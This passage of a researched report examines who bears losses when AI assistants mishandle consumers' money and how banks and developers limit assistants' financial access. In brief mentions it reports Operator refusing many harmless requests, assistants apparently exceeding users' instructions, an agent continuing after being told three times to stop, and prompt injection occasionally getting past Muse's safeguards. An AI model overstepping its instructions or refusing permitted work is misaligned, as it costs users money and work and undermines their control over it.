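Even with the gate, about one run in eight in the experiment ended in damage. The experiment also doesn't measure the harm the gate does when a complaint is justified, because every accusation in it was false. A gate that blocked every reversal would have scored perfectly. In the December example, the money did go to the wrong J. Martin, and waiting for more evidence would use up some of the five banking days for a reversal. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant gather the bank's records and alert the customer immediately, while the gate holds only the recall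 or a second payment.

### Rehearsing the response

When the reconciliation program reports the December error, the customer should quickly revoke the assistant's access at the bank, cancel any other payments it has scheduled, and ask the bank to reverse the transfer. She should also save the logs and, if she has another $1,200, pay her landlord by hand.

Practising this takes perhaps an hour. She could revoke the assistant's access from her phone, restore one deleted file from the backup, and find the bank's number for payment errors. Yue would have learned from such a test that she couldn't stop her agent from her phone. Crane would have found out before losing the original data that his newest accessible backup was three months old.

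## Who bears the loss when an assistant errs?

If a customer tells her assistant to pay a builder a $5,000 deposit and it sends him $50,000, she could try to recover the other $45,000 from her bank, the builder or the assistant's developer. According to Goodwin, the American rules on claims against banks are largely settled, mostly in the banks' favour, while the rules on claims against developers are unsettled.

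### The bank's liability under US law

Regulation E covers most electronic payments from American consumers' bank accounts, including ACH and instant payments. It limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer (eCFR, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*). If a thief uses a customer's debit card and she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, her loss is generally capped at $50. If the builder's $50,000 counted as unauthorised, the bank would have to bear nearly all of it.

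Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the account holder starts it "without actual authority" and the account holder gets no benefit from it. The customer can reasonably argue that her assistant had authority to send $5,000 and no more. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone she "furnished" with an access device, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* counts cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices, so a bank password almost certainly qualifies.

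The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, covers a very similar case, in which a customer gives a relative or co-worker access to her account. If that person "exceeds the authority given", she is "fully liable" until she notifies the bank. If the same rule applies to an assistant, the customer bears the $45,000 loss.

She might object that an assistant is not a "person", which, according to Lexaris, the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. This probably doesn't help her. If the "person" is the company that runs the assistant, she gave that company access and the exception applies. If no other person was involved, the transfer looks like her own. A court could still decide that a rule written for relatives and co-workers doesn't suit software.

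Her position is better if the bank agreed to the limit. If she connected the assistant with a token capped at $5,000 and the bank let $50,000 through, she can argue that the bank made an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E requires it to investigate and correct. Her claim is also stronger if the bank's own assistant made the mistake. Under the commentary, customers are not liable for erroneous transfers by a bank's employee, though a court would have to decide whether software counts as an employee.

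Wire transfers have separate rules under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. According to Goodwin, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if she didn't authorise it. An assistant that knows her password and can read her messages would pass that procedure.

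Article 4A also covers payments made for too much. The customer doesn't have to pay the excess if she and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, she followed it, and the bank would have caught the mistake by following it too. Most households probably have no such agreement.

### What the banks' new terms can and cannot do

Several American banks changed their terms in late 2026 to make customers responsible for what outside assistants do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of terms that took effect on 24 November, warns that requests sent through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". National Law Review (2026) reports that Chase's terms, effective from 1 January 2027, treat a customer who gives an agent access as authorising everything it does.

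Citi made a similar change in November. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* quotes a spokesperson saying that customers who grant such access "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents". According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, customers are responsible even if the assistant leaks their login or someone hacks it, but the new terms don't cover Citi's own AI agents.

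These terms can't remove the protection that federal law gives customers. The United States Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024) bars any agreement with a consumer from containing "a waiver of any right conferred or cause of action created by this subchapter", the law behind Regulation E. Without this rule, any bank could end its customers' protection by adding a sentence to the contract they must accept to open an account. A bank may still promise more protection than the law requires.

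But there may be little protection to remove in the case of the builder's $50,000, because the exception for people given access already puts the loss on the customer. The new terms also resemble older ones about human helpers. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for their delegates' transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

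The ban on waivers matters more in two other situations. In the first, a criminal steals the customer's login from the assistant's developer and empties her account. She never gave the criminal access, so the transfer is probably unauthorised under Regulation E, regardless of Citi's terms.

Realtid reports that Wells Fargo requires customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it if the bank asks. The bank explained that customers can grant and withdraw this authority outside its systems, so it can't always tell when they have. But Regulation E ends a customer's liability when she notifies the bank, and it doesn't mention proof that she also changed the assistant's settings. A bank that received her notice but refused a refund because she lacked that proof would probably be asking for more than the law allows.

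Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop and it carried on. Under Regulation E, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer also told the bank. Summer Yue told her agent three times to stop, but if it had been making payments, those messages would not have protected her. A customer who wants to stop an assistant should therefore also call her bank.

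Even an unenforceable term can cost customers money. Someone who reads that she is responsible for everything her assistant does may never make a claim she would have won.

### Claims against the builder or a shop

The builder generally has to return money that the customer sent him by mistake. If he spent it in good faith, a court may let him keep some or all of it. If the whole kitchen costs $50,000, he may also argue that the extra money was an early payment, though a similar argument failed for Revlon's lenders on appeal. The customer at least knows who the builder is and where to find him, which she might not if the money had gone to a stranger. If she paid by ACH, the rules also permit a reversal when the amount is wrong.

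If the assistant was supposed to buy one $5,000 sofa but ordered ten, the customer has probably agreed to buy all ten. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed the terms. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* quotes the Act's introduction, which states that the actions of such programs "will bind the user of the machine".

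UETA also lets people undo some mistakes. Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, a customer can avoid the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's software if that software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also promptly tell the other side once she learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from what she received.

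Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers an assistant's mistakes. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, argue that users can reverse a transaction if their assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and that developers can't remove this right by contract. But the rule refers to an error by a human dealing with someone else's software. It clearly fits a customer who types "10" instead of "1" into a shop's ordering bot, but fits poorly if she asked for one sofa and her own assistant ordered ten. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Act's drafters meant the provision to cover only human errors and left mistakes by software to other rules.

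One of those other rules may let her cancel the order if she and the shop had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a code to confirm any order over $10,000, and the shop skipped it. The ordinary law of mistake is harder to use. Stern and Greenwood explain that the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms her, and that she must not bear the risk of it. The shop must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for ten identical sofas to a one-bedroom flat might give the shop reason to know. Whether people accept the risk of mistakes by choosing to use an assistant is an open question.

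If she paid by credit card, she could also refuse delivery of nine sofas and dispute the charge for them. Goodwin notes that the card rules in Regulation Z define authority broadly enough that the purchase arguably counts as authorised, but they also let customers dispute charges for goods they did not accept. The shop would usually bear the loss, even though it sent what the assistant ordered.

### British rules on authorisation and fraud

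In *Banks want AI to manage your money*, the British consumer lawyer Dean Dunham imagines an assistant that moves £50,000 instead of £5,000 into a savings account. If the account is in the customer's own name, she can usually move the money back, but if the assistant had sent it to a builder, the builder would have to agree to return it.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she didn't consent in that way, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She usually bears no more than £35, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that someone used her login is not necessarily enough. As in America, a bank can't contract out of these duties to consumers.

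The regulations have no equivalent of the American exception for people given access, so the British customer has a better argument. If her banking app showed her £50,000 and she approved it without looking, she consented. If she approved £5,000 and the assistant submitted £50,000 without asking again, she can say she never consented to that payment. The bank might reply that she agreed to accept whatever the assistant submitted, or that sharing her password was grossly negligent. Dunham thinks the result could depend on the permissions she gave, how the bank authenticated the payment and what went wrong.

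Britain's reimbursement scheme for scams would not help a customer whose assistant added a zero to a payment to her builder. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams over Faster Payments, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The scheme applies only if someone deceived the payer, and the builder did not deceive anyone. A customer tricked into sending £50,000 to a fake builder would probably get nearly all of it back, but the customer whose assistant made the error would have to rely on the recovery procedure for mistaken payments.

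The difference makes some sense, because the receiving bank gave the scammer an account and may have missed signs of fraud, whereas an honest builder's bank did nothing wrong. It is less clear what should happen if a planted email fooled the assistant and the customer never saw it.

### Claims against the developer

Developers try to avoid liability through their terms of service. According to Proskauer, the makers of early AI assistant devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and asked users to cover claims arising from the products' use. A court might refuse to enforce such terms if they were too well hidden or extremely unfair.

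Goodwin points out that, without enforceable terms, the case would depend on what the user asked for, how the assistant interpreted the request and what records exist. The kitchen customer has a relatively strong claim because $5,000 is a clear limit. She would have a weaker complaint about an impractical flight connection that met every condition she had set. She would also have a good argument if the developer had designed the assistant to favour its commercial partners, an example Proskauer raises, because the loss would then result partly from the developer's choices.

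American courts generally don't let people use product liability law to recover purely financial losses, so a user who loses money through an assistant's error would probably need a claim based on contract or consumer protection law. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill, and their contracts can't exclude this duty. But the user would have to show that the developer fell short of this standard, and one rare mistake doesn't prove that.

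The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A developer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but a court can presume either point if she shows that it is likely and the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

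However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. These include the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. If the assistant deleted a family's photos, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but could claim little if a free backup restored everything. They could not use the directive to recover €45,000 sent to a builder. PocketOS could not have used it for its lost booking records, because they were business data.

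The directive also does not cover a breach of privacy on its own. Someone whose diagnosis an assistant leaked could claim under it only if the leak caused a covered kind of damage, such as a medically recognised psychological illness. The GDPR separately allows compensation for distress if an organisation broke data protection law.

### Voluntary protection, from cards to collateral

Some companies have chosen to cover assistants' mistakes. American Express introduced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, according to the design studio Ergomania. It protects cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error, provided the customer's intention to buy was authenticated. It might cover a mistaken order for nine extra sofas, but it would not cover a bank transfer to a builder.

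By contrast, the American retailer Target's terms state that a purchase by a customer's shopping agent "is deemed a transaction authorized by you". Ergomania points out that ordinary card disputes have no category for an assistant's mistake, so a customer who asked for one sofa and got ten must either accept the purchase or say that she did not authorise it, which isn't quite true.

In April 2026, a paper by a team from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations proposed a more general system, the Agentic Risk Standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes the standard's three parts. An escrow account holds the fee for the assistant's work until someone verifies that the work is done. Companies must put up collateral before their assistants can use customers' money. An underwriter can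 charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the assistant makes a mistake.

For a report or a set of slides, escrow is enough, because the customer risks little more than the fee. For a payment, the assistant needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, so the underwriter matters most. If an assistant sent ten times the intended amount in one of every 10,000 transfers of $5,000, and nobody recovered the excess, the underwriter would need to charge $4.50 per transfer to break even. If the error rate were one in 1,000, the underwriter would need to charge $45, which few people would pay to save a few minutes. The researchers acknowledge that estimating these risks accurately is the main obstacle.

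### Accurate records that do not settle the dispute

To use any of these remedies, the customer may have to show what she told the assistant to do. In the builder's case, the bank's records show a valid login and a transfer of $50,000, and the builder's records show he received it. The developer's records show that the customer asked the assistant to send $5,000. All three sets of records may be accurate, but none proves that this transfer came from that request. She might have made a second request, or sent the money herself.

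Luitel argues that each company can verify only the part of a transaction that it sees. He proposes giving each task a reference number that would appear in every company's records and link them to a signed copy of the limits the user approved. Companies would check those limits before each action and keep records in a form that reveals later changes. Google's AP2 mandates do part of this, but they don't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

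Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), introduced on 21 July 2026, would address some of the problem. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep records of their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorised an agent. But Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's request to the final result across companies. NIST's early work on agents' identity and permissions has started with agents inside organisations and left consumers' agents for later.

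Missing evidence hurts whoever has the burden of proof. In the United States, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. According to National Law Review, the bank can't tell an agent using a customer's password from the customer, and the agent leaves no separate trail. A customer who honestly explains that her assistant sent the money helps the bank's case despite the missing trail, because she admits that she gave the assistant access. If she brings a claim against the developer, she has to prove it, and the best evidence may be on the developer's computers. She should therefore save a copy of her instructions and the assistant's replies as soon as she notices the mistake.

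### Who has a reason to prevent the next mistake?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. With AI assistants, different companies can prevent different mistakes.

| Who pays | What they can do about the error | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Set limits and withdraw access | She can't inspect the model or measure its error rate |
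| Bank | Cap or delay unusual transfers | It may block useful assistants as well as bad ones |
| Shop | Query strange orders before accepting them | It pays for purchases that customers merely regret |
| Developer | Check each payment against the user's request | It may charge more or refuse to make payments |
| Card company or insurer | Charge more for risky assistants, or exclude them | It needs reliable data on errors |

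The developer can probably prevent the tenfold transfer most cheaply. Suppose its assistant makes a million $5,000 transfers a year and adds a zero to one in 10,000 of them. If nobody recovers the excess, customers lose $4.5 million a year. A program that compares each amount with the user's request might cost $200,000 a year and catch 90% of these mistakes, saving customers about $4 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a safeguard can be well worth building and still do little for the developer's profits, because the developer gains only a better reputation if customers bear the losses. Each customer also has little reason to investigate, since the average loss is $4.50 per transfer.

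The banks' new terms therefore put the loss on the person who knows least about the assistant's error rate. They usefully give her a reason not to share her password. But once she has set a sensible limit, making her pay when the assistant exceeds it doesn't encourage her to do anything more.

If the developer had to pay for every loss, customers would have less reason to check payments, and some might claim that an assistant had misunderstood them when they had just changed their minds. Leaving customers with a small fixed share of each loss, like the excess on an insurance policy, would give them a reason to be careful without ruining them. The British scam scheme lets banks deduct up to £100 from most claims for this purpose. Banks should probably also pay when they fail to enforce a limit they have accepted, because only they can make sure it works.

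A developer also has to be able to pay. Stern and Greenwood found that many companies that supply language models put much of the liability on the businesses that build assistants with them, in some cases without a cap. A small assistant company could face claims from both its customers and its model supplier after a single faulty update, and go bankrupt before paying any of them. The Agentic Risk Standard's collateral would help only if it were large enough to cover many customers' losses at once.

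## How have developers and banks traded usefulness against these risks?

Developers and banks decide much of the tradeoff between usefulness and risk before a customer asks for anything, by choosing what an assistant can do in her accounts. Between January 2025 and November 2026, their choices ranged from having the assistant refuse every bank transaction to letting it shop and send email.

### Operator's refusals

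When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it let the assistant buy groceries but trained it to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI also barred Operator from buying or selling shares because it judged the risk too great even with a person supervising. On artificial test requests, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

The confirmation step could still catch the other 6% of banking requests. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so if the two safeguards failed independently, about one banking request in 200 would get past both. The failures probably aren't independent, because if Operator doesn't recognise a request as banking, it may also not recognise that the request needs approval.

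This caution made Operator less useful. On OpenAI's standard test of chat requests, it accepted 55% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious. The test did not include banking tasks, so it measures Operator's general caution rather than how often it refused reasonable payments.

### Read-only finance in ChatGPT and Claude

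In May 2026, OpenAI added a personal finance feature to ChatGPT for some paying American users. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), customers connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. ChatGPT can then see their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts.

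Operator could refuse a forbidden request only if the model recognised it as forbidden. ChatGPT's finance feature doesn't rely on the model to block payments, because its connection to users' accounts doesn't allow them. This also makes the feature more useful for questions about money, since fewer of them need to be refused.

Anthropic made much the same choice in Claude Personal Finance, which it began testing with paying American subscribers in November 2026. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* quotes a company statement that the feature "can't move, manage or invest your money". The feature also connects through Plaid. Mint reports that Claude can see balances, credit limits, the last four digits of account numbers and up to 24 months of transactions, and that it doesn't ask for or store bank passwords.

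Both companies still warn users about mistakes. Anthropic tells them to review the transactions behind Claude's calculations and confirm important numbers with their bank. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no replacement for professional financial advice. The feature's default model scored 79 out of 100 on a test that OpenAI developed with finance professionals. The score combines accuracy with the quality of the advice, so it isn't the percentage of answers that were correct.

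An example in OpenAI's announcement shows why the warnings matter. ChatGPT makes a savings plan for someone who spent about $1,620 on dining between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. The plan caps dining at $450 a month and lists the saving as $200, although the cap would save only about $50. It also overstates the savings from its caps on shopping and transport. Even with the plan's strictest grocery target and $30 from cancelled subscriptions, the total saving is about $350 a month, half of the stated $705.

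The plan then recommends automatically transferring $500 a month into savings. A user who followed it would move about $150 a month more than she had saved, which could eventually overdraw her account. OpenAI may have simplified the example for the announcement, and the person in it earns $110,000, so she could probably absorb the difference. Someone with less to spare might not notice the error until a bill went unpaid.

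Users of both products also give up some privacy. Two years of transactions can reveal payments to a therapist, a church or a divorce lawyer. If a ChatGPT user disconnects her accounts, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but the financial details in her old conversations remain until she deletes those conversations. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on conversations in Claude's finance hub. OpenAI applies the user's general training setting, which Engadget notes is on by default.

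Neither assistant is certain to stay read-only. OpenAI plans to let users apply for recommended credit cards inside ChatGPT, with help from the software company Intuit. In the United States, an application usually leaves an inquiry on the applicant's credit file for two years, even if she changes her mind the next day. Claude users can already add outside tools that do more than Anthropic's own feature. Financial IT's *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026), a press release, advertises one that turns financial goals into "automated actions". A customer who has read that Claude can't move her money therefore needs to check which other tools she has connected to it.

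### Muse and the power to act

Meta went much further in September 2026 with Muse, a personal assistant that can send email, book travel, fill in forms and buy things. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises less effort and better results, such as a higher price for a used car or a lower bill. Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app.

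A separate program called Sentinel controls everything Muse sends to the internet and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. The user decides whether Muse may only read her email or also send messages. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that she can also limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Muse asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Meta's executives told Axios that they didn't want it to ask about every small action, because users would start approving requests by reflex. The experiment with Claude Code's testers, who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, suggests this worry is justified.

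For payments, Muse can use Link, a digital wallet from Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once, so a leaked number is of little use to a thief. Link's protection also covers lost or damaged goods and offers free returns on eligible purchases. This helps if the assistant buys the wrong item, but it wouldn't recover rent sent to the wrong person.

Muse can also use passwords without seeing them, because Meta keeps them in separate storage. This makes it harder for a planted email to trick Muse into revealing a password. But if Muse logs in to a bank with the customer's password, only Meta's controls limit what it does there. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection attacks occasionally got past Muse's safeguards in tests before the launch.

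| Assistant | What it may do with money | When it asks first | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Buy things, but not make bank transactions or trade shares | Before purchases | Help with banking, and with some harmless requests |
| ChatGPT personal finance (May 2026) | Read balances, transactions, investments and debts | Never needs to, as it can't pay | Privacy, and the time to make each payment herself |
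| Claude Personal Finance (November 2026) | Read balances, credit limits and two years of transactions | Never needs to, as it can't pay | Privacy, and the time to make each payment herself |
| Muse (September 2026) | Buy things and act in connected services | Before purchases, emails and other sensitive actions | Privacy, stored logins and control over smaller actions |

How the companies plan to make money may also affect how they design these products. Anthropic says its finance feature has no ads or sponsored recommendations. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but it told Axios it was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta earned a commission on purchases, it would have less reason to add steps that make users reconsider before buying.

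### The banks' decisions of October 2026

Five weeks after Muse's launch, several large American institutions announced limits on outside assistants. The table draws on the banks' statements and National Law Review's summary.

| Institution | Policy on outside assistants | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from acting in customer accounts | Read-only data through firms such as Plaid |
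| Citi | Doesn't let them log in or make transactions | Read-only data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised assistants from moving client money | Its own assistant, Charley, with read-only connections for others planned |
| Bank of America | Limits access and wants a person to approve money leaving an account | Read-only data, while the bank works out who is liable |
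| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk, with no outright block | Acting in accounts, though the bank can limit or end access |

MoneySense reports in *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) that the Canadian banks RBC, BMO and TD decided to block personal AI assistants, while National Bank was only monitoring them. According to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, some smaller American banks are giving assistants access.

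The large banks' main argument is about control. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said of an AI assistant that has a client's password, "We can't control it, the client can't control it", as quoted in Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his reason was to protect customers from harm, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

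There is little evidence of actual harm. Axios, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some assistants appeared to go beyond their users' instructions. Reuters separately confirmed that banks were blocking assistants, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the claim about exceeding instructions came only from Axios. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its systems, although Axios had listed it among the banks dealing with the problem. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

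The lack of confirmed losses is only mildly reassuring. Muse had been available for less than seven weeks when Axios published its story, and customers may not report a mistake they believe was their own fault. Banks may also miss some assistants. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by assistants that use customers' logins, but National Law Review says banks' systems can't distinguish such assistants from the customer. Schwab can detect at least some of them, since Wurster said it blocked major assistants ten to twenty times a week, though that is a tiny number for a company with tens of millions of accounts.

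### Security and cheap deposits

Banks also profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay little or no interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. The Paypers reports an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that paying 3% on this money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. An assistant that automatically moved idle cash to the best account could force them to pay more interest or lose the deposits.

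The $47 billion is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it is calculated as if banks had to pay 3% on every dollar. If assistants moved or repriced a tenth of the money, the cost would be $4.7 billion. Some of the deposits probably belong to businesses, which wouldn't hand their accounts to a household assistant. Even a few billion dollars a year, though, gives banks a strong reason to move slowly.

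The banks' behaviour doesn't show which motive matters more. Wells Fargo has a large share of these deposits and did not block assistants, which is hard to explain if banks cared only about deposits. The blocks also cover bill payments, which customers would make anyway. All these banks let read-only assistants see balances, so an assistant can still tell a customer that her money earns 0.1% and could earn 4%. But many customers will do nothing with that information, and the banks lose deposits only when someone moves the money.

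PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is also building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash. The bank can secure its own tool more easily than an outsider's, and can also choose which accounts the cash can go to. Concern for security and a wish to control where the cash goes would therefore lead the bank to the same decision.

A better test would be what banks allow once they can identify an assistant and enforce limits on it. A bank worried only about security should then accept both a $50 payment to an electricity company and a capped transfer to the customer's own savings account at another bank. If it accepted the payment but refused the transfer, it would more likely be trying to keep deposits.

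### Does blocking push users towards sharing passwords?

One objection to the blocks is that they may make customers less safe. If a bank offers no approved way for an assistant to pay bills, a customer who wants this has to give the assistant her password, which removes every limit on what it can do.

Customers had already given their logins to assistants when the banks announced their blocking policies, and Schwab was already stopping attempts to use them. The timing therefore doesn't suggest that the blocks started the practice. People also shared passwords with budgeting apps for years when banks had announced no such blocks and many offered no better connection. The lack of a better connection seems a more likely cause than the blocks.

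A block that works can even discourage customers from sharing passwords, because they gain nothing by giving an assistant a password it can't use. Wells Fargo's policy may encourage sharing more than JPMorgan's does, since an assistant with a password may still be able to act on a Wells Fargo account. Bank of America has warned customers not to share passwords with assistants (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*), but a warning alone gives them no other way to get their bills paid.

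The claim that blocking increases password sharing is plausible but unproven, while the case for giving customers a safer alternative is fairly strong. Testing the claim would require comparing how often customers share passwords at banks with different policies, before and after each policy began. No bank appears to have published such figures.

### How much autonomy people want

It is also hard to find good studies of how much control over their money people want to give an assistant. PYMNTS reports from its own research that consumers want an assistant to ask permission before completing a purchase, and that 37% of AI "power users" already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking. These findings are compatible, because someone can rely on an assistant for advice and still want to approve each payment.

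People may also answer a survey differently from how they act after a month of being interrupted by approval requests. Most users of Claude Code had switched off at least some of its permission checks. Someone might let an assistant reorder cat food but want to approve any payment to a new person, and a single question about "handling money" would miss that difference. A more useful study would give people an assistant that can spend small sums of real money, vary the amount, the payee and whether the payment can be cancelled, and record which payments people choose to approve themselves.

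### The case for each kind of access

Full delegation helps most when the customer would otherwise do nothing. Someone who is ill, overworked or bad with paperwork may pay late fees every month, and advice from a read-only assistant only gives her more to do. It is also her money, and Sacks argues that banks should support assistants that customers direct. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his example of American Express, which has an authorised connection in Muse that users can limit or revoke. But if an assistant can send any amount to anyone, a single error can empty her account, and at current error rates the expected loss on a large transfer can easily exceed the value of the time she saves.

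Read-only access works well for a customer who needs help working out what to do. An assistant can find a forgotten subscription or a better savings account, and the customer then spends a few minutes acting on what it found. This also gives her a chance to notice a mistake, if she checks the advice before following it.

Blocking assistants outright makes most sense as a temporary measure. Within a year or so, banks may know much more about how often assistants err and who is liable. Until then, blocking avoids possibly permanent losses and the risk of one fault hitting many customers at once. But customers bear most of the cost of waiting, in late fees and lost interest, while banks keep the cheap deposits, so banks have a reason to wait longer than their customers would want. JPMorgan has given no date for letting outside assistants act in accounts.

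Approved connections with limits are the most promising compromise, because the bank can enforce the customer's choices without having to trust the assistant. The bank could give the assistant its own token, let it send $1,200 a month to the customer's landlord and nothing else, and cancel the token when the customer asks. The bank would also know which payments the assistant made. According to National Law Review, Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let companies identify when a personal assistant is acting for a customer. Identifying an assistant does not limit what it can do, however.

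The CFPB's 2024 open-banking rule would have required American banks to share account data with companies that customers authorised, and would have stopped banks from charging for it. Banking groups sued the day it was issued, a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without banks having to comply. The CFPB is revising the rule and still has to decide whether banks may charge fees and who can act as a customer's representative. Fees would give banks a reason to build better connections, but high fees could also keep out assistants that compete with the banks' own. A right to share data also doesn't require a bank to carry out payments that an assistant requests.

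Britain has gone further. Since 2022, its competition regulator has required the largest banks to let authorised firms move money between a customer's own accounts, including to another bank, within limits the customer approves in advance. Such transfers threaten American banks' cheap deposits. The system predates today's assistants, and its limits don't improve an assistant's judgment. An assistant could still move $1,200 into savings the day before the rent is due, but the money would be in the customer's own account, and she could usually move it back.
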